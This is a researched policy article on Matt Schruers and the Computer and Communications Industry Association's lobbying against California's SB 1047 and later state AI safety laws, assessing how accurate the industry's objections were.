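# Matt Schruers and the tech industry's case against state AI safety bills

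## Who is Matt Schruers, and whom does he speak for?

Matt Schruers is president and chief executive of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade group that lobbies for technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. In 2024 CCIA opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It has since fought other state AI bills and wants a single national standard instead. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states are regulating AI themselves. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers argued the industry's side in a debate with a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate on 1 December 2026.

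Schruers is a lawyer with an undergraduate degree from Duke University and a law degree from the University of Virginia, where he sat on the law review's editorial board, according to CCIA's current biography, *Matthew Schruers*. He then practised intellectual property, antitrust and administrative law at Morrison & Foerster, according to an older biography, also titled *Matthew Schruers*, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. He joined CCIA in 2005 and became vice president for law and policy in 2010. CCIA promoted him to chief operating officer in June 2019 (CCIA, 2019). That December, Ed Black, who had run the association since 1995, announced his retirement, and the board voted to make Schruers president (CCIA, 2019). Alongside these jobs, Schruers taught intellectual property and internet law at Georgetown and American University for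 more than ten years.

The same 2019 announcement also lists intermediary liability among the fields he worked in during private practice. This is the law on when a company is responsible for other people's material that it carries, and it was one of the central disputes in internet law for two decades. CCIA's main complaint about SB 1047, that it would make developers responsible for what strangers do with their models, raises much the same issue. Whether Schruers himself framed it that way is unknown, but the argument would have been familiar to him.

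### What CCIA is

According to CCIA, seven technology chief executives founded the association in 1972. Its main office is in Washington, with others in Brussels and the United Kingdom, and its motto is "open markets, open systems, and open networks". CCIA estimates that its members employ more than 1.6 million people and invest over $100 billion in research and development. Axios' *Big Tech's shifting lobbying army* (2019), a guide to the industry's lobby groups, described CCIA as defending the technology giants against charges of monopoly, and named Google, Facebook and Amazon as members. Schruers testified on competition to the House Judiciary Committee that year. CCIA took up AI late, and its earlier work on copyright, antitrust and internet law shaped its approach.

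CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives. Google and Meta train some of the most capable AI models. Amazon also trains models, and it rents out computing power that other companies use to train theirs. CCIA has been open about both interests. In October 2023, Josh Landau, its senior counsel for innovation policy, said in a statement (CCIA, 2023) that members had built industry-leading models and that many other models were trained on members' cloud services. SB 1047 covered both businesses. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a staff analysis of the bill, describes duties for developers and separate duties for the companies that supply the computing power.

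OpenAI and Anthropic, the other two leading American developers, are not among the members that CFO Dive names. OpenAI's known memberships are in other groups. It joined BSA, the software industry's association, in July 2024 (BSA, 2024), and Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) lists it as a member of the Information Technology Industry Council. CCIA has backed Anthropic in court, but in three statements on the case it never calls the company a member. Anthropic does have an indirect tie to CCIA through Amazon, which Reuters describes as a major backer of Anthropic.

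So CCIA does not speak for every frontier laboratory, or for the whole technology industry. The committee's analysis of SB 1047 records support for the bill from "a host of tech companies" and opposition from a coalition of industry associations.

Trade associations get most of their income from members' dues, and large companies usually pay more than small ones. CCIA is a not-for-profit trade association, but its public description of itself doesn't state its income or how much each member pays, so it is unclear how much influence the four giants have within it.

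CCIA also does not explain there how it settles on a position. In most trade associations, the staff draft one, consult the members with a stake in it, and publish something all of them can accept. A CCIA statement is therefore weak evidence of what Google or Apple thinks, because each company may want more or less than the common text. The text will also tend to reflect what members share, which in this case is a dislike of legal exposure and of having to meet fifty sets of rules.

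CCIA voices its positions in several ways. Its press office issues statements with a quotation that reporters may attribute to a named staff member. CCIA's *Team* shows that its state policy managers divide the country by region. They testify and write to legislators and governors. A litigation centre files lawsuits and amicus briefs, which give a court the views of an outsider to the case. A research centre produces economic studies. Trevor Wagener, the chief economist, wrote the association's estimate of what overriding state AI laws would be worth to the federal budget.

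CCIA also signs letters that other groups have written. In September 2025, Jose Torres of the industry group TechNet, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce and others asked Newsom to veto AB 56, a California bill on social media (Torres, Daylami et al., 2025). Aodhan Downey, not Schruers, signed the letter for CCIA.

### The terms of the dispute

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because that definition shifts as the technology improves, it is awkward to use in a statute. Legislators usually rely on something they can count instead, most often the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House, would apply to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case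 for One AI Rulebook* (2026). SB 1047 used both computing power and cost, and called models above its threshold *covered models*. Both thresholds are based on the resources used to train a model, which legislators hope indicate what it can do.

Training produces a model's *weights*, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, while others publish them. In this debate, an *open-source model* means one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, though stricter definitions require more, such as the training data and code. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but a company that has published the weights can't do any of this for copies already downloaded. Someone else may also have trained those copies further for their own purposes.

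*Developer liability* makes the company that trained a model legally responsible for harm the model helps to cause. Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on a power station. The criminal is clearly liable. The question is whether the developer should be liable too, and if so, whether only when it was careless, only while it still controls the model, or even when a stranger has altered a downloaded copy. SB 1047 would have required developers to file safety plans with California's attorney general, who could have held them liable if models "they directly control" caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). CCIA and its allies read the bill as imposing much broader liability.

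*Federal preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state rule gives way when nobody could obey both it and a federal rule. Congress can also write a clause that displaces state rules on a whole subject, even where they don't conflict with federal law. The main dispute is over how much such a clause displaces. For example, a federal law might give AI companies fifteen days to report a serious incident, while a state law gives them three. The three-day rule survives if the federal law is a *floor*, meaning a national minimum, but not if it is a *ceiling*, meaning that states may not require more than Congress did.

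A *moratorium* bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and Congress can impose one without writing any federal safety rule. The industry wants to escape what it calls a *patchwork* of state laws with different definitions, duties and penalties. The term is partly a complaint, and supporters of state action see the same variety as a set of experiments.

### What Schruers has said about AI

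The known record in Schruers' own name is short: seven written statements and one panel appearance in three and a half years.

The earliest dates from 20 June 2023, when three members of the House proposed a twenty-person national commission to study AI and recommend policy. In the statement from CCIA (2023), Schruers thanked them for gathering information before writing rules, and said that any eventual regulation should encourage beneficial uses "without slowing innovation by American companies". He accepted that regulation might come but did not commit the association to anything about its content.

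The next statement came almost twenty-two months later, on 8 April 2025, the eve of a House hearing on AI and competitiveness. SB 1047 had been introduced and vetoed in the meantime. CCIA (2025) quoted Schruers on the need for energy, data centres and computing capacity. He cited recent advances by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as a reminder that the United States is in "a global race for technology leadership".

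Five weeks later, on 13 May, he took a side on state law. A House committee had proposed a moratorium on enforcing state and local AI regulation, and he said the association was "encouraged by the proposed moratorium on inconsistent AI regulatory processes" (CCIA, 2025). The word "inconsistent" makes the proposal sound narrower than it does in the association's own summary, a few lines above the quotation, which describes a moratorium on state and local regulations without that limit. By that description, the moratorium would also have covered state laws that agreed with one another.

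In 2026 he spoke more often, but mostly about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. After disagreeing with the company over how the military could use its AI, the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, a label officials normally keep for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. CCIA joined three other trade groups in amicus briefs against the designation. On 26 March, in CCIA's *Tech Industry Welcomes Court Ruling on Pentagon's Anthropic Dispute* (2026), Schruers welcomed the preliminary injunction that Anthropic had won in California. When an appeals court in Washington declined to block the designation soon afterwards, he criticised the court in CCIA's *DC Federal Court Denies Motion to Stay Pentagon's Action Against Anthropic*.

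On 27 August, after the California court found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, Schruers said in CCIA's *Tech Industry Encouraged by California Federal Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) that the government should not use the label "as punishment for a difference of views". This is his most forceful statement on any AI matter, but it concerns procurement law and the treatment of contractors. He took no position on the restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep on its models.

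The other two items concern national rules. One is a comment that CCIA (2026) issued on 20 March about the White House's legislative framework, and the other is the December panel.

Schruers appears to have said nothing in public about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the loss of human control over AI. He also appears to have said nothing about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He came closest at the December panel, where, by Keith's account, he asked what an AI audit would measure and said that safety requirements should not put needless barriers in the way of AI development. These are a lawyer's points about how rules are written, and they don't show whether he considers the dangers behind these bills real or how likely he thinks a disaster is. His silence is poor evidence that he thinks one unlikely.

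### Who spoke on SB 1047

Most of CCIA's early comment on AI came from Landau. When a Senate committee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023, Landau asked legislators, in a statement from CCIA (2023), to see where existing law already applied before adding to it. He also spoke for CCIA (2023) that June, when Senator Chuck Schumer announced a framework for regulating AI, and for CCIA (2024) in May 2024, when Schumer backed $32 billion in federal AI spending. On copyright, Ali Sternburg, then vice president for information policy, defended AI training as *fair use*, the doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's permission. Jonathan McHale, who handles digital trade, spoke for CCIA (2025) on limits to chip exports in January 2025.

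CCIA divided the work the same way on SB 1047. Because it was a state bill, the state policy director, Khara Boender, handled it. CCIA attributed to her both its statement of 29 August, as the bill headed to Newsom (CCIA, 2024), and its statement of 30 September welcoming the veto (CCIA, 2024). Schruers appears to have made no statement of his own on SB 1047, before the veto or since.

That is no sign that he disagreed. He was president throughout, and the association says that it asked Newsom for the veto. State staff have continued to handle state bills. When CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, the letter came from Kyle Sepe, a state policy manager. Other people's statements can easily be taken for Schruers's. Broadband Breakfast's profile of him, for example, presents him as leading the industry's side, but its figures come from Wagener and its warning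 about Connecticut comes from Sepe. Only the remarks on the White House framework are his.

CCIA also hosts two coalition papers opposing the bill on its website. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated 23 August, urged members of the state Assembly to vote no, and the Chamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) went to Newsom on 6 September. The floor alert objected to "untenable liability risks" and quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Boender's statement, six days after the alert, echoed this language, referring to "untenable liability" and goals that were "well-intentioned, but poorly informed".

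CCIA opposed SB 1047 under Schruers, and it is fair to hold him answerable for that as its president. But Boender and the Chamber's coalition wrote the statements opposing it. The coalition, for instance, called chemical, biological and nuclear risks "speculative", which is a stronger claim about the danger than any Schruers has made himself.

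## Why did CCIA oppose California's SB 1047?

CCIA's main complaint was that SB 1047 "holds developers responsible for the unforeseen uses of technology", as it put it in a statement of 29 August 2024. It said regulators should instead go after those who misuse the technology. CCIA also signed coalition letters with complaints about safety certificates, computing thresholds, open-source models, cloud customers and the role of the states. Some of these were fair objections to the March 2024 version of the bill but poor objections to the version that reached Newsom, because the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had rewritten much of it in between.

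### The March version

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The 20 March version applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest existing models had probably used about a tenth as many operations.

Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after other people had modified it. A capability was hazardous if it made it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure,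 $500 million of damage through a model doing on its own what would be a crime for a human, or anything of comparable severity.

A developer that made the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. Without the determination, a developer could still train the model, but only with cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It then had to test the finished model and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, or 30 per cent for later violations. After actual harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could also ask a court to order the model's deletion.

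### The August version

The Legislature removed the positive safety determination, the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division before passing the bill at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It no longer covered a model just for performing as well as one that met those thresholds.

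The final text also had a rule for companies that *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would itself count as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, a state agency would update the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

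Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, roughly the disasters on the March list, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026.

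In mid-August, Wiener amended the bill to require "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the new phrase in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, which is the usual test in negligence law. The same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The caps stayed at 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, calculated only on computing cost, so a developer that spent $100 million on computing would pay at most $10 million for a first violation. The attorney general could also seek uncapped damages.

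### Certifying a model before training it

Eight industry groups signed the coalition's letter of 26 March, with Naomi Padron signing for CCIA. They argued that the bill put developers in a "catch-22", because a developer couldn't train a model until it had declared the model safe, but had to train and test the model to know that it was safe. The Judiciary Committee's staff rejected this in their analysis for the hearing on 2 April, saying that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could make the declaration. The staff expected that most could not, and would train their models under the bill's safeguards.

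The coalition had misread the bill, but the mechanism was still odd. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose June analysis strongly supported the bill, found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists". The committee removed the mechanism, partly because it saw little sense in exempting any model of that size, a reason the coalition would not have liked.

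Y Combinator, which funds startups, had warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener (2024) defended the perjury clause that July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replying that perjury requires a knowing lie, not just a wrong prediction. He dropped the clause in August anyway, and also let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training. The coalition had largely got what it wanted on this objection, and it acknowledged changes on perjury and on the timing of training in the California Chamber of Commerce's floor alert of 23 August.

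### Liability for other people's misuse

In the same alert, the coalition told Assembly members that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from a model built on theirs, even if they had no role in building that model and regardless of what third parties had done. It compared the bill to a law that would make the designers of powerful engines guarantee that nobody would ever use one to build a dangerous car, and would hold them automatically liable for the results even if the engine had no defect.

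This account of the bill was inaccurate. A developer was liable only if it had broken one of its duties. The main safety duties required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and they concerned mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and comparable disasters. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable. The coalition also complained that critical harms included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign counted only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

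A closer analogy would be a law requiring the engine maker to check whether people could easily turn its engine into a weapon, take sensible precautions, and keep it off the market if the risk remained unreasonable. Engine makers might object to that law too, but it would be much less absurd than the one the coalition described.

The coalition was right that a third party's crime would not automatically excuse the developer. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models did not pose unreasonable risks, which meant considering what criminals might do with them. It also voided contract terms that passed the liability on to customers. CCIA's word "unforeseen" is harder to defend, because negligence generally depends on what a careful company could have foreseen. A developer would rarely breach a duty of reasonable care by missing something that nobody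 could have predicted.

Wiener also exaggerated in his reply. He pointed out in July that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, and called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller". He wrote that only the attorney general could sue under the bill, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Even the final text went further, allowing a penalty when there was an imminent threat or when a violation caused any bodily harm or property damage. The new liability also came on top of tort law.

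Anthropic, which expected to fall under the bill, told Newsom in August that the amended version's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had been heavily involved in keeping the final version from becoming too burdensome. Anthropic's view is useful evidence because it had its own money at stake and still thought the duties bearable. But it sells access to its models without publishing their weights, so it would have avoided the bill's hardest problem.

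### Open-source models

The coalition argued in March that developers could not publish a model's weights if they had to be able to shut it down. The wording at the time gave them grounds for worry because it did not specify whose computers a shutdown had to cover. The Legislature's print of 16 April defines a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". On a broad reading, a developer would have needed a way to switch off copies on strangers' machines, which no developer could do. Users had downloaded Llama 3, Meta's open-source model, more than eight million times in a single month, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

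Wiener maintained that he had never intended this, and the objection no longer applied once the final text limited the duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer". The coalition had also warned that the incident reporting rules would make developers monitor every downstream use of an open-source model. That objection no longer applied either, because by August developers did not have to report on modified copies outside their control, and an incident counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

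The objection about downstream liability had merit. A company can't recall published weights, so it has to get its precautions right before release, and users can often remove them with a little fine-tuning. The Assembly privacy committee recognised the difficulty. Under the June text, the original developer was responsible for copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed for the bill to cover a model. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer than in the GPT-4 estimate.

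The August amendments did not solve this. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model had no duties under the bill. The original developer was the only one with duties for cheap modifications, which are likely to be the most common.

Opponents feared that companies such as Meta would try to reduce their liability by no longer publishing model weights, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Startups that couldn't afford to train their own models would then have nothing to build on. The coalition exaggerated when it described the bill as "foreclosing" the open-source release of large models, because a developer could publish if it had taken reasonable care and no unreasonable risk remained. But a developer would have had to keep the weights private if its tests showed that cheap fine-tuning made the model a real help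 to someone building a weapon, and that no safeguard would survive. Supporters could fairly say that this was the point of the bill, but it was still a real restriction for Meta, a CCIA member.

### Who would have owed what?

In its alert, the coalition raised the case of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. A company might spend $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publish the weights. A stranger might then spend $50,000 fine-tuning a copy on chemical weapons data and use it in an attack that kills hundreds of people.

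Most of the company's duties under SB 1047 fell before release. It had to test the model using a procedure that also addressed later modification, take reasonable care over safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, it was still subject to yearly reviews and audits, but it had no duty to shut down the stranger's copy. The stranger had no duties under the bill because they had spent far less than $10 million, though criminal law would apply in full.

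The company's liability would have depended on how it had behaved. If it had tried similar fine-tuning itself and found that the result added little to what anyone could look up, it would have had a strong defence. If it had skipped that test, or seen the danger and published anyway, the attorney general could have sought damages and up to $15 million in penalties for a first violation.

If a firm instead spends $25 million on fine-tuning, it can buy about 3.3 × 10^25 operations at the same price per operation. That crosses both thresholds, so the firm becomes the developer of a new covered model and takes on the full set of duties.

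The final text also contained what looks like a drafting mistake. Its definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the stranger's $50,000 version was not a modified copy, so the company's duties about modified copies did not cover it. Wiener's side almost certainly meant the opposite. The attorney general could also have argued that the original model had materially enabled the attack, but a court would have had to decide.

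### Cloud customers

The bill also set rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, such as Amazon and Google. When a customer used enough to train a covered model, the company had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for. The company also had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the computing the customer was using. The coalition called this intrusive and warned that customers would move to foreign providers. The amendments removed a separate duty to publish uniform prices but left most of the other requirements in place, so this objection still applied.

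However, the coalition quoted outdated wording in the California Chamber of Commerce's veto request of 6 September. It quoted a test of whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, which was the spring wording. The bill on Newsom's desk used "train" instead. The coalition also repeated the engine analogy and the "any potential harm" claim almost word for word. It seems to have reused much of its case from earlier drafts without checking it against the final text.

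### State or federal standards

The coalition also argued that AI safety standards were a federal matter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already writing guidance under an executive order from President Biden, and in March the coalition wanted California to wait for that guidance. No amendment could have fully met this objection, but the final text required developers to consider NIST's guidance and did not apply where federal law preempted it.

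Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Representative Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom for a veto. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) had already answered Lofgren on 11 August. He wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". The coalition insisted that the federal government was acting, but much of what it cited was voluntary. It also weakened its argument by offering in its veto request to support a California order or bill the following year, perhaps based on NIST's standards.

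### Computing power as a measure of risk

In March the coalition called the definition of a covered model both too broad and too narrow, because a large model might be harmless and a small one dangerous. Wiener replied that performance rises predictably, on average, with the computing power used in training. Existing models had shown warning signs in safety tests but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to test anything substantially larger. By this reasoning, the threshold determined only which models to test, not which were dangerous.

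The privacy committee accepted that the number could prove wrong in either direction, so it wanted a state agency to update it. But the amendments strengthened the coalition's point about narrowness. The March text had covered smaller models that performed as well as the largest. The coalition attacked that clause as unclear, the Judiciary Committee's staff agreed, and Wiener later removed it. The final text was easier to apply, but it did not cover a newly trained model that cost $90 million, however dangerous. The privacy committee also warned that if computing became cheap enough, even models above 10^26 operations could fall below the $100 million line, which only the Legislature could lower.

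The coalition was right about this in both March and August, but it did not ask for the obvious remedy, a bill that covered more models. It also changed its tone about the danger, from writing in March of "very real risks" from small malicious models to calling weapons risks "speculative" in August.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and his explanation centred on computing power. Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. The coalition had made much the same arguments in March, when it complained that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk applications.

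He disagreed with the coalition about the role of the states, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. His message does not address CCIA's main argument, and it mentions neither developers' liability for other people's misuse nor open-source models. He did call for "severe consequences for bad actors", which sounds like CCIA's language, but he did not suggest that developers should be exempt.

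The day after Newsom vetoed the bill, Boender praised him in CCIA's statement for rejecting a "heavy-handed and misguided" bill, and the association repeated its complaint about unforeseen uses. The veto message gives no sign that this complaint persuaded Newsom. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener protested that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms in time to amend it.

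## How has CCIA responded to AI rules passed since then?

CCIA objected to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's SB 5, all of which became law. The California and New York laws cover frontier models and require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. The two laws now largely match, which weakens CCIA's claim that states are creating a patchwork of rules, at least for the most capable models. But Illinois has since required outside audits, which California and New York do not.

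### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. The group reported in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill that September. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final votes, the bill's heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about those risks and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident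 causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees working on safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the disclosure rules. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

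CCIA took the position "oppose unless amended" in a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Wiener had already made large concessions in the September amendments, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, removed independent audits due to start in 2030, ended whistleblower protection for contractors, and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered. The committee attributes these changes to opponents' concerns in general, so it is unclear how many CCIA won. The three groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but kept their position.

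Some of their remaining complaints were weak. They said the 15-day reporting deadline was inflexible because a company might not yet know all the facts, but the bill let companies amend a report later. They also objected to sending the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, although a developer could propose another reasonable schedule. They called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error", but that was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. They had a point that the bill gave companies no time to fix an honest mistake, and they wanted at least 60 days.

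They also asked Wiener to state that a developer's duties did not extend to models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The same argument had arisen over SB 1047, but it mattered much less under SB 53, which penalizes a developer for failing to publish, failing to report or breaking its own framework. A stranger's misuse does not in itself put the developer in breach. The request was still reasonable, and Wiener could have granted it with little downside.

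Their best objection was that the bill relied too heavily on company size. A small developer can build a dangerous model, they wrote, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Newsom's experts had warned of the same problem. The September amendments had made it worse by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. However, the groups overstated the problem by writing that the bill covered powerful models only if companies above that threshold had made them. Smaller frontier developers still had to report incidents and publish basic information about each model.

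Anthropic supported SB 53. It told legislators that it also preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It added that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did.

CCIA maintained its objections to SB 53 after Newsom signed it. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (October 2025), two of its state policy managers, Aodhan Downey and Kyle Sepe, repeated the objections about small developers, modified models and trade secrets. They described the joint letter as "opposing" the bill and did not mention the condition. CCIA's *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025), a two-page summary of that year's state legislation, warned that SB 53's compliance burdens might slow AI development but did not estimate by how much.

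### New York's RAISE Act

Downey and Sepe were comparing SB 53 with a bill that New York's legislature had passed in June 2025 but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed. They were right that this version of the bill differed from SB 53. It required incident reports within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also required developers to safeguard against unreasonable risks of critical harm, including risks from uses outside their control, which was close to what CCIA had opposed in SB 1047. CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill.

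The comparison had two flaws even then. It gave California's deadline as 15 days and left out the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which made the gap look wider than it was. It also called New York's threshold for harm "more stringent", but New York counted only disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. California's casualty threshold was about half that, so its law covers more events on that measure.

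Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. Her office put the new maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, groups the signed act with California's SB 53 as a light-touch law that mainly makes developers disclose their precautions. An early version of RAISE required outside evaluations, but under the signed act, as under SB 53, developers only have to say whether they used any.

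The two laws now largely match, although RAISE kept the 72-hour deadline and CSIS lists it as one of the few frameworks without whistleblower protection. The differences CCIA stressed most in October 2025, over penalties and responsibility for third parties, had mostly been removed by the time RAISE became law. The article is therefore a poor guide to the rules developers now face, though it describes the bill CCIA opposed fairly well.

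### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, addresses *algorithmic discrimination* rather than catastrophic risk. The term means unlawful bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and it is unclear whether it took effect then in its original form. CCIA's position on the act is also unclear. Neither the association's 2025 summary nor its December 2026 announcement on state AI laws mentions Colorado. The closest indication of its view is its argument in Connecticut that civil rights and consumer protection laws already cover many of the harms people associate with AI.

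CCIA says it persuaded New Hampshire legislators to remove broad liability from a chatbot bill, and it planned to repeat the approach in Connecticut and Florida. Instead, it opposed Connecticut's SB 5 outright at a hearing on 4 March 2026. The bill covered companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, automated hiring decisions and whistleblowers at frontier developers. Sepe objected to nearly all of it in CCIA's *Comments on CT SB 5* (2026).

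Several of Sepe's points were good. The bill said that AI-generated content must be "marked and detectable" but defined neither word, so a company could not tell whether it needed a visible label, hidden data in the file, or both. It also judged chatbots by whether they put validating a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the user's safety, which is hard to judge before release. Sepe also warned that a duty to detect certain kinds of "ideation" in users could push companies to monitor private conversations and keep more data.

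Other points were less convincing. Sepe wrote that terms including "frontier developer" would cover customer service chatbots and workplace software. But *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, by the state's main business lobby, CBIA, describes the frontier developers under the whistleblower rules as mainly large, well-capitalised companies. CBIA also had reservations about those rules.

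CCIA also made two requests that would be difficult for a legislator to satisfy together. It asked for precise definitions, so that companies would know in advance what the law required, and for flexible principles, arguing that detailed rules go out of date. Sepe argued, for example, that if legislators had written two-factor authentication into law, they might have blocked passkeys, a newer and more secure way to log in. But where the bill allowed flexibility, by referring to technical feasibility and the state of the art, he objected that this left companies uncertain.

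In May, Sepe asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5. He wrote, in a letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, that SB 5 "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", repeating a heading from the March comments. A veto was unlikely from the start. According to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026), Lamont had helped develop the bill with the attorney general and Senator James Maroney in response to federal inaction. He signed it, and a ceremony was planned for 2 June.

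Connecticut's law is milder on employers than Colorado's approach. Its hiring rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and it does not address algorithmic discrimination, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, a Holland & Knight briefing. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that when an automated process contributes to a decision against someone, the employer must give the main reasons and let the person correct certain data. The first parts of the law took effect on 1 October 2026.

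### Illinois and the argument over audits

In 2026, Illinois went further than California and New York on one point by enacting SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits.

CCIA had already argued against audits in New York. Downey and Sepe wrote that a mandatory audit would add "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". They gave no evidence that an audit wouldn't increase safety, and there is an obvious case that it would. Under SB 53, the public learns about a company's precautions mostly from the company. An outside auditor could check whether the company follows its own framework. Otherwise, that is left to whistleblowers and to investigators after something has gone wrong.

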